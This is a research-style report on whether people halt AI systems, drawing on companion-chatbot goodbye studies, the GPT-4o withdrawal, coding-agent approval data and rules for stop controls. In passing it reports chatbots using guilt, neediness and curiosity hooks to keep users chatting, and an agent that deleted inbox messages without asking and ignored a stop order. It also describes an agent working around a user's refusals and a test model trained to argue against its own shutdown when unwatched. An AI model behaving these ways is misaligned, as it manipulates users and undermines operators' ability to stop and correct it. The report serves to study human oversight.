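All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline claim that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages, which started from a very low baseline. The most effective tactic added about 82 seconds to the chat. Part of its effect comes from its design, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back. The researchers also chose when the goodbye happened, so participants had no reason of their own to leave, and people who did have one might not have stayed.

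### What kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether participants' feelings could statistically account for the extra engagement. Participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. One participant answered a needy message from Jessie with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Curiosity accounted for the extra engagement after the hook. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests they sent short retorts.

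Guilt may still matter in longer relationships. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt after a single short chat with a stranger. Participants also gave their ratings only afterwards, which is the same weakness as in the ladybird experiment.

Feeling rude seems to have mattered, though the questionnaire didn't cover it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. About 43 percent of these people were polite, 15 percent reacted negatively, and 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave. When Jessie claimed to have grabbed them by the arm, 43.5 percent of those who wrote back were still polite, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening.

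In the inequality, this politeness belongs to *S*, the social discomfort of stopping. Curiosity fits better under *C*, the practical burden, because a person who leaves misses whatever the chatbot was about to say. An AI agent at work could also make someone curious, for example by telling the hospital supervisor, just as she is about to stop it, that she should know something about Thursday's clinic.

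A further experiment tested whether the hook works better after a longer acquaintance. Its 1,160 participants talked to Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye, and the hook worked equally well in both cases. But ten extra minutes are a poor substitute for months of use, and the hook relies on curiosity, which people can feel without a relationship. Trying the needy message on people who had used the same companion for a year would be a better test of attachment.

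The last column of the table suggests that a plea can discourage one kind of halting and encourage another. The needy and restraining replies made it harder to end the conversation but made people much readier to give up the app. The second result comes from people imagining a company's app, not from users deciding whether to leave a companion they knew. The hook kept people in the conversation longest without making them want to leave the app, so companies have an incentive to use it. De Freitas and colleagues argue that such tactics fit legal definitions of manipulative design.

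### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users can end their own conversations, but only the company can withdraw the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Although ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a companion app, some users gave their version a name, such as Rui or Hugh, much as bomb-disposal crews named their robots.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Existing chats moved to the new model, and Willison (2025) pointed out that there was "no deprecation period at all". According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) mentions a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

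The next day, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman described people's attachment to particular models as stronger than their attachment to earlier technology. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was surprised by this attachment and told Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that not continuing to offer GPT-4o had been "a miss".

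OpenAI then limited the model without withdrawing it. In September 2025, the company announced that ChatGPT could pass sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This partial halt also drew protests.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model after an earlier withdrawal because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". According to OpenAI, newer models now offered more warmth and more ways to adjust it, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said it "didn't make this decision lightly", and this time it didn't reverse it.

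The statement didn't mention safety. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a summary of a newspaper report, cites sources as saying that OpenAI scrapped GPT-4o partly because the company had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. If that is right, the August protest helped keep a hard-to-control model in ChatGPT for another six months. But OpenAI had presented the first removal as an upgrade, so the episode doesn't show that users could have reversed a shutdown OpenAI openly justified on grounds of harm.

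### What the protest changed

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, but OpenAI had given in to protests in August, when there were fewer posts. The amount of protest therefore can't explain why the August withdrawal failed and the February one succeeded. By February, OpenAI had given notice, changed the newer models and waited until most people had moved to them.

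A share of 0.1 percent would mean 100,000 people for every 100 million users, so the figure may make the remaining group sound smaller than it was. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, the share must have been higher among paying customers, the only ones who could choose GPT-4o.

Some users are still campaigning to save GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位, describes an October proposal for OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that others could run it. Developers can still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but this access will end in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

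OpenAI also planned to retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice in September 2025 but kept it after users complained. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* quotes a user who called one of its voices "one of the most comforting parts" of using ChatGPT. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a new retirement date, 11 December, according to the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). Protests seem to have delayed the retirement of both the model and the voice.

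Not all the protesters were grieving. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or the relationship, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could give two reasons). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) calls the movement a grief reaction and "not a rational assessment of capability loss", which is too simple given these figures.

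Lai's analysis of 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest also suggests that the way OpenAI withdrew the model mattered. Of the 31 posts that described the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced", 52 percent also made demands about rights, compared with about 15 percent of the other posts. Coercive language had no such link with expressions of grief. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 31 such posts, but people can evidently resent losing a system without being asked even if they don't love it.

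The users could neither halt GPT-4o nor keep it running, but their attachment affected the decision because OpenAI stood to lose customers and goodwill. Their reluctance to lose the model thus became part of *C* for OpenAI, even if nobody there felt anything for it. The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose the supervisor feels no more awkward about stopping Ava than about stopping the plain log, but expects complaints from receptionists who are fond of Ava. Using the earlier invented figures, if dealing with the complaints is as bad as 12 minutes of tedious work, the belief she needs before halting Ava rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

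### Grief and closure

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied how people react when a chatbot changes or disappears, or when they give it up themselves. They gathered 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums, mostly about Character.AI and Replika. A language model picked out 86,551 posts that might describe such an ending, and the researchers analysed about 800 by hand, stopping when further posts added no new patterns.

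People who gave the chatbot a personal name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or soulmate tended to write about heartbreak and crying. Those who treated it more like a tool mostly complained about poor service. Because the human terms and the grief appear in the same posts, this link doesn't establish that anthropomorphism causes grief. People in distress may describe a chatbot in more human terms than they did while it was working. Grieving for a chatbot that a company has withdrawn is also different from being unwilling to switch it off.

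Many users distinguished between their companion and the software it ran on. When the companion's manner changed, they blamed the company and thought the real companion was still there, for example "trapped behind the Safety Layer". They then tried to get around the restrictions or move the companion to another service. One user knew the restored version would fail again but felt addicted to trying.

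An operator could make a similar mistake with a faulty agent. If the supervisor decides that a bad update has interfered with Ava, she would know something was wrong but see Ava as the victim of the fault rather than its source. She may then spend the afternoon trying to get the old Ava back while the agent keeps cancelling appointments.

People who thought a loss was final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 gave GPT-4o's users good reason to think its withdrawal wasn't final, which may partly explain why some were still campaigning 14 months after the first removal.

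People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. One set firm rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character. Another, whose companion had helped them realise they were transgender, left because they wanted to live more fully offline. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that these users coped better because they knew what had ended and who had ended it.

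The evidence that people cope better when they choose to leave is mixed. The paper's summary table lists repeated attempts to fix the loss as a common response even among people who had left by choice. A married man who uninstalled a role-playing app because it was taking over his life wrote that he felt empty and broken. People who choose to leave may also cope better because they were already less attached or had decided the relationship was bad for them, so choice itself may contribute less than the comparison suggests.

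### From users to operators

These users differ from operators in ways that probably exaggerate the effect of attachment. They chose to spend time with a chatbot, and the protesters were a vocal minority even among them. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. These people were not responsible for what GPT-4o did to others, and the drone interviews and automation experiments suggest that responsibility makes people more careful. A user who feels better after talking to a chatbot has little reason to suspect it, whereas a supervisor sees the agent's mistakes.

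People can also become attached to a system they use for work. In Lai's sample, 192 posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 93 of these also expressed attachment. One person called the model "my partner in my creative business". Wu found a similar overlap. Of 2,597 posts that valued the model's personal support or a shared history of working with it, 63 percent also cited trust or the relationship. These figures come from people who were protesting, so the overlap is probably smaller among ordinary employees.

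Losing a familiar system also causes practical problems for people who use it at work, as it would have for the operator of the bomb-disposal robot Elly. Lai describes users who had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built their routines around them.

The little evidence available about developers suggests that they are not attached to the chatbots. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, known online as Roon, called GPT-4o an "insufficiently aligned model" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon". Altman said that a coming update to GPT-5 should annoy most users less than GPT-4o did. Outside developers also seem to have protested less. On OpenAI's community forum, a thread objecting to the January 2027 shutdown had no replies by mid-November.

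In an earlier episode, people whose job was to examine a model were apparently less easily charmed by it than those who simply used it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers were concerned about its tone and style.

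A few remarks and one test are weak evidence about staff in general, and employees who were fond of GPT-4o had little reason to say so in public. Developers also handle many models and usually expect a newer one, whereas the supervisor may work only with Ava for years. No study appears to have measured how attached people become to an AI system they are paid to supervise, or whether attachment affects how readily they stop it.

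Employers could test this with drills. They would randomly assign supervisors to a plain agent or one with a persona, then plant the same kind of fault after a week, three months and a year. If attachment makes people reluctant to halt an agent, the extra time supervisors take to stop the one with the persona should grow over the year. It should shrink if they simply get used to the persona.

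## Coding agents: how often people refuse or interrupt

A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests its own work while the user watches text in a window, and the software records when the user stops it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to the company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Claude Code has a name, but its social presence is much closer to that of the hospital's plain log than to Ava's. If social presence were the main thing keeping people from halting AI systems, these users should halt theirs readily.

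### Ways to stop a coding agent

Before a coding agent starts, it may present a plan, which the user can accept or reject. While it works, it may show a *permission prompt*, a request to run a command or change a file, which the user can allow or refuse. The user can also interrupt the agent while it is running, without waiting for a prompt. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers also set limits in advance and check the finished work.

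Refusing an agent's request is the weakest kind of halt, because it blocks one action and leaves the agent running. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a programmer who had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the programmer couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals.

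An interruption is meant to stop everything an agent is doing, but it can also fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without asking. She was willing to halt it and told it to stop, but it didn't.

### Approving more and interrupting more

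Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and this rose to over 40 percent of sessions by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

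The first trend suggests that people supervise less as they gain experience, and the second suggests that they supervise more. The trends are compatible because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and so rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who has turned off the prompts can only stop the agent by interrupting. Anthropic therefore concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

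This switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose that people interrupt m percent of turns when they approve actions by hand and a percent when approval is automatic, and that experience changes only how often they use each mode. If sessions in both modes have equally many turns, then

**0.8m + 0.2a = 5**

**0.6m + 0.4a = 9**

The solution is m = 1 and a = 21, so people would have to interrupt 21 times as often in automatic sessions, which seems too large a gap. Experienced users probably also interrupt more within each mode, perhaps because they take on harder tasks or notice sooner that the agent is going wrong. People who disliked supervising the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

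Few of the interruptions look like emergency stops. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Some had got enough help to continue by themselves. Claude itself classified the 500,000 interruptions, so these categories are approximate.

Independent data suggest a similar rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, though they had little time to do so, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds. After about 46 percent of prompts, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. These developers were early adopters and may be fussier than most, but how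 often they objected suggests that they didn't find it very awkward to contradict the agent.

### The habit of approving

The same users rarely refuse a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97 percent approval rate, up from 93 percent in the company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. How people respond to dangerous commands is better evidence.

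Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command.

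Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the likely reason, since people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times. But unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, some of the drop could have another cause. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw it late.

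The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the result while promoting an automatic check that replaces most of the prompts.

Developers' own accounts make the result more believable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code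 sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

The inequality describes these approvals poorly because it assumes that the person has formed a belief about the harm. Refusing one command has little downside, so *C* and *S* are both close to zero and even a small *p* should be enough to justify it. But people who approve from habit never estimate *p*. The burden that matters to them is the time spent reading. If reading a command carefully takes 20 seconds and one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user spends about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command. Both figures are invented, but they show why skimming can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo. It is much less sensible when the command could wipe a company's customer database.

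### Adding a second reviewer

An organisation might respond by having two people approve each command. If each misses 86.4 percent of dangerous commands and their misses are independent, about 75 percent (0.864 × 0.864) would get past both, and the pair would catch about 25 percent. Under the same assumptions, it would take 16 reviewers to catch 90 percent.

Even 25 percent is optimistic, because some dangerous commands look routine to almost everyone. Let q be the chance that a reviewer catches a particular command, and let it vary from one command to another around an average of q̄. Two reviewers who are otherwise independent catch, on average,

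**1 − (1 − q̄)² − Var(q)**

Any variation in how obvious the commands are therefore reduces what the pair catches. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the most obvious fifth of commands and 4.5 percent of the rest. Each still catches 13.6 percent overall, but the pair now catches 22 percent. If all reviewers catch the same commands, the second reviewer adds nothing.

The reviewers may also tire at the same time. Two people who have each seen 50 prompts and catch 5 percent would together catch about 10 percent, even if their misses were independent. Replacing one of them with someone fresh, who catches 17 percent, would raise this to about 21 percent. Each reviewer may also read less carefully because the other is supposed to be reading too.

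In the 1,053-tester study, Anthropic ran its automatic check on the same commands, which allows a partial test of independence. The counts below are calculated from the published totals.

| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the program had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the program allowed. They refused only 6, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The program doesn't get tired or bored, yet it tended to miss the same commands as the testers. Two people reading the same prompt would probably share at least as many misses.

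### What the prompt leaves out

Some prompts are hard to judge even when read carefully. In 31 of the 290 incident reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal the damage either, because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

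Yan's experiment suggests that people refuse more when a prompt states the consequences in plain language. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked these seven about 60 percent of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94 percent of the time. Their choices reflected what each action would do. 27 of them refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 4 refused to let it call the airport.

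Plain wording can't account for the whole difference between 60 percent and the testers' 13.6 percent. More than a third of the actions in the simulated day deserved a refusal, so paying attention was far more worthwhile than in ordinary coding. Participants also saw only 18 prompts. Another group saw 10 prompts, including all seven unrequested actions, and blocked 54 percent of those seven, so cutting the number further didn't obviously help. A fairer test of wording would show the same dangerous command to some people as code and to others as a sentence such as "this deletes all customer records".

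A visible sign of trouble can also make people look more closely. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the fault made a check fail, participants readily found it. When the faulty code passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 percent of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. Accepting output because it passed a check is a form of automation bias.

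Programmers' extra vigilance after a visible failure may not last. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are too small to show how quickly attention fades.

### Why people reject plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. The agent shows equally few social cues in both cases, so social presence is unlikely to explain the difference.

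The comparison exaggerates how passive people are about commands, because a session can have many prompts for each plan. If a user has a 3 percent chance of refusing each prompt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal in 16 prompts is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39 percent. Refusals probably cluster in certain sessions, so in practice it would take more than 16 prompts to reach that chance.

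People also have better reasons to read a plan. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a command may mean little to them. Users also tend to set goals themselves. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 percent of those on how to do it. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't started, and it may only mean asking for a different plan. Plans also probably appear too rarely for people to approve them out of habit.

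Milgram's experiments are a loose parallel. The people who expected that they would stop were judging the whole procedure as they imagined it, while his volunteers faced it one switch at a time.

A simpler possibility is that plans deserve rejection more often than commands do. Users may reject many harmless plans because they wanted something else. Researchers could test whether people spot danger better in plans than in commands by hiding the same fault, such as deleting the only backup, in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

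If people do judge plans better, the hospital could have its booking agent propose its changes as a plan before making them. If the agent planned to cancel 41 follow-up visits because the consultant was away, a supervisor who knew that another doctor was covering the clinic could reject the plan. If the agent instead asked about each cancellation separately, she might be approving from habit by the tenth.

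### Experiments that vary the persona

None of these coding studies compared a sparse agent with a sociable one. All 1,053 testers dealt with text prompts, so we can't tell from their refusal rate whether a name or voice would have changed it. But the rate does suggest that a plainer interface wouldn't be enough. Replacing Ava with a plain window may lower *S*, but the hospital's supervisor could still approve cancellations from habit or fail to see what they would do to patients.

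The closest experiment from 2026 varied who had supposedly written a set of documents, but did not involve running agents. According to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a researcher named Wiles and her colleagues gave managers five documents containing errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Some managers read that the documents were written by an unnamed AI tool, some by an AI team member called Alex-3, and some by a human colleague called Alex. The study began with 1,261 managers and kept 813 responses as reliable, according to SUCCESS.

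Overall, the supposed author made little difference to how closely managers checked the documents. But managers at companies that already listed AI agents on their organisational charts monitored Alex-3's work 16 percent less intensively than the unnamed tool's and caught substantially fewer mistakes. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that they also shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. One manager said colleagues ask why "Kevin", the company's AI agent, made a mistake.

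This is weak evidence that a name alone makes people less careful. Alex-3 had a position on the team as well as a name, and the effect appeared only in a subgroup. Companies that put AI on their charts may differ from others in many ways, including how much they trust it. Still, a supervisor who shifts accountability to the AI, as Cummings feared people would, could be slower to stop Ava even if doing so doesn't feel awkward. The managers reviewed finished documents, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would interrupt an agent at work.

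No published experiment appears to have varied a coding agent's persona or voice and counted how often people interrupted it. Repeating the 1,053-tester study with a sociable agent would be inefficient because so few people refuse the dangerous command. If a persona cut refusals by about a quarter, from 13.6 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 1,260 people per version of the agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a similar proportional fall in rejected plans, from 39 to 29 percent, would take only about 350 people per version, each reviewing one plan.

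## Rules and designs for stopping an AI system

Anyone using a coding agent can interrupt it, yet most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on making sure people can stop an AI system. Rules about pressure not to stop mostly cover companion chatbots, and in the United States they mostly protect children.

### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article also names automation bias as something makers must enable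 overseers to stay aware of.

None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

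The hospital's booking agent may not come under Article 14, because the list includes the triage of emergency patients but doesn't mention routine appointments. If the article did apply, the supervisor would get her stop button and some warning about over-reliance. The warning is meant for operators whose *p*, their belief that something is wrong, is too low. Article 14 doesn't address *S*, the social discomfort of stopping, and wouldn't prevent the maker from giving the agent a name, a voice or a plea to stay on.

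*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does too little about design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can tell the supervisor that people over-rely on machines, but the hospital decides how many cancellations she has to check in an hour. Another article of the Act, which the amending law also postponed, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

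### The right to leave a chatbot

China's rules deal more directly with how users leave a service. In April 2026 five government agencies issued interim measures on services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way out, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and must not obstruct the exit by carrying on the interaction.

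A companion that responds to "log off" by saying it has one more thing to tell the user would seem to break this rule, whatever emotion it appeals to. It is less clear whether an ordinary goodbye, like those De Freitas and colleagues sent to companion apps, counts as a request to leave. Article 20 also requires providers to give notice before they end a service. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users no notice before replacing the model in August 2025, but replacing a chatbot's model may not count as ending the service.

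Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, although the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. The measures exclude work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction and cover only services offered to the public. A hospital's internal agent would probably be exempt even if it had Ava's voice.

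About a dozen US states passed laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, and most of these laws exempt business and developer tools, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses the kind of manipulative goodbyes that researchers have studied. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a companion chatbot from simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete the account. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes the same ban in the enacted law.

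That wording covers needy replies well but fits the curiosity hook, which kept people in the chat longest, badly because a companion can promise one more thing without expressing distress. To apply the law to the hook, a court would have to rely on a vaguer part, such as the ban on statements designed to discourage breaks. China's rule avoids this problem because it bans the obstruction itself without listing emotions.

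Oregon's ban on messages that simulate emotional distress when a user says goodbye also protects users the company has reason to believe are minors (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). New York followed on 28 October with a law banning a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for under-18s. Penalties could include shutting down the chatbot (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026).

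These rules on goodbyes protect adults less, although adults supervise AI systems at work. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would go further by banning simulated distress when any user leaves, unless the user is an adult who has switched the feature on.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that sets out how its models should behave. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

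A model that accepts shutdown without resisting could still say things that make its supervisor feel guilty or persuade her to wait until the end of the day.

### Nine design measures

No published experiment appears to have tested any of the measures below by comparing how often operators halt a faulty AI agent with and without it. Some measures have been studied in situations much closer to this than others. In the table, *C* is the practical burden of stopping and *H* is how bad the harm feels to the operator.

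| Measure | Intended effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control outside the conversation | Lowers *S* | Inferred, mainly from Milgram |
| No objection while stopping | Lowers *S* and *C* | Tested with a harmless robot |
| Reversible pause before deletion | Lowers *C* and *S* | Inferred |
| Neutral shutdown display | Lowers *S* the next time | Tested on how people described a shutdown |
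| Affected people shown vividly, AI kept plain | Raises *H* and *p* | Parts tested in other settings, never together |
| Authority to stop stated in advance | Lowers *C* and *S* | Inferred |
| Practice drills | Lowers *C*, keeps *p* from drifting down | Inferred |
| Second person without daily contact | Adds a separate judgement of *p* | Inferred |
| Automatic stops | Makes willingness unnecessary | Tested on dangerous commands in a coding study |

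### Keeping the agent out of the decision

A stop control can sit outside the conversation, like the emergency stop on a factory machine. The supervisor then doesn't have to tell Ava anything or interrupt it. Milgram's telephone condition suggests this would make stopping easier.

Another, more practical reason for a separate control is that a typed "stop" works only if the agent obeys it. The agent that was emptying a safety researcher's inbox did not obey when told to stop. The control should therefore cut off the agent's access to the booking system directly. However, this may interrupt a change halfway through, and somebody may press the control by accident.

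Designers can also prevent the agent from objecting while the supervisor stops it. Participants in Horstmann's study left the robot on far more often when it pleaded. Removing a frightened plea loses almost nothing, but removing every argument could hide important information, because the agent may have data showing that stopping now would leave 12 patients with no appointment. The hospital could have the booking system list the unfinished changes, so that the supervisor gets this information without relying on the agent's account or being persuaded by it.

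It is hard to check that a language model won't argue against being shut down. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a small model trained to do so only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the habit, and none could distinguish this model from a control model without it. Retraining a small share of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour did distinguish them, because the model with the hidden habit picked it up faster. A hospital can't easily run this test, but the model's maker could. The researchers haven't yet compared their method with other audits under realistic conditions.

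### Pausing and shutting down

Pressing stop usually ends a running program and leaves the underlying model intact. The agent may still lose its unfinished work and whatever it has stored about the job. A *reversible pause* would preserve both, and deleting them would require a separate, later decision.

Suppose that a pause reduces the practical burden of stopping from 15 minutes to 5, because the supervisor no longer has to reconstruct the bookings by phone. With Ava's voice (*S* = 7) and the same *H* of 40 minutes as before, the belief she needs before she stops the agent falls from 0.55 to 0.30. This assumes that the pause doesn't reduce her guilt, though it might. Bartneck's participants hesitated before a switch-off that would supposedly erase the robot forever, but nobody has compared this with a reversible one.

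A lower threshold also means more pauses when nothing is wrong, and patients have to wait during each one. Pausing can become a way to avoid the decision. For example, the supervisor pauses the agent, a backlog builds up, and someone restarts it without having found the fault. The hospital could require a named person to record what was wrong before anyone restarts the agent.

It matters how the display shows that the agent has stopped. Most people described Oberlender and Erel's robot arm neutrally when it folded slowly instead of collapsing. On a screen, a neutral message might be "Stopped at 14:02, 12 changes unfinished". An animation of Ava falling asleep would be a poor substitute if it made Ava more likeable, as folding did for the arm. A calm display can also falsely reassure people, so "Stopped" should appear only after the booking system has confirmed that the agent can no longer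 change anything.

### What the supervisor sees and knows

The hospital could remove Ava's persona and make the patients more visible, for example by showing the patient's photograph and waiting time next to each cancellation. Milgram's same-room condition and the photographs in the children's hospital's records suggest this could help, but the donation experiments suggest it might only upset the person deciding whether to stop the system.

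Showing the supervisor the affected patients reduces their privacy. It can also skew her decision, because stopping the agent affects patients too. If the screen shows only the people whose appointments the agent is cancelling, she won't see those whose urgent scans it is correctly bringing forward, and she may stop it too readily. Showing both groups would be fairer but would give her more to read. Puscas warns of a similar problem in weapons, where displays meant to explain an AI system add complexity that can compromise human control.

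A supervisor who sees the harm may still not act if she doubts that she is allowed to. A written rule could say that she may pause the agent whenever she has a serious doubt, without asking anyone, and won't be reprimanded if the agent turns out to be right. Reassurance seemed to be enough for the undecided participants in Őrsi's experiment, though the researchers hadn't set out to test it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

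Such a rule will produce some mistaken stops, and the hospital has to accept them. If a manager reprimands the first person who makes one, other staff will learn that the rule doesn't mean much.

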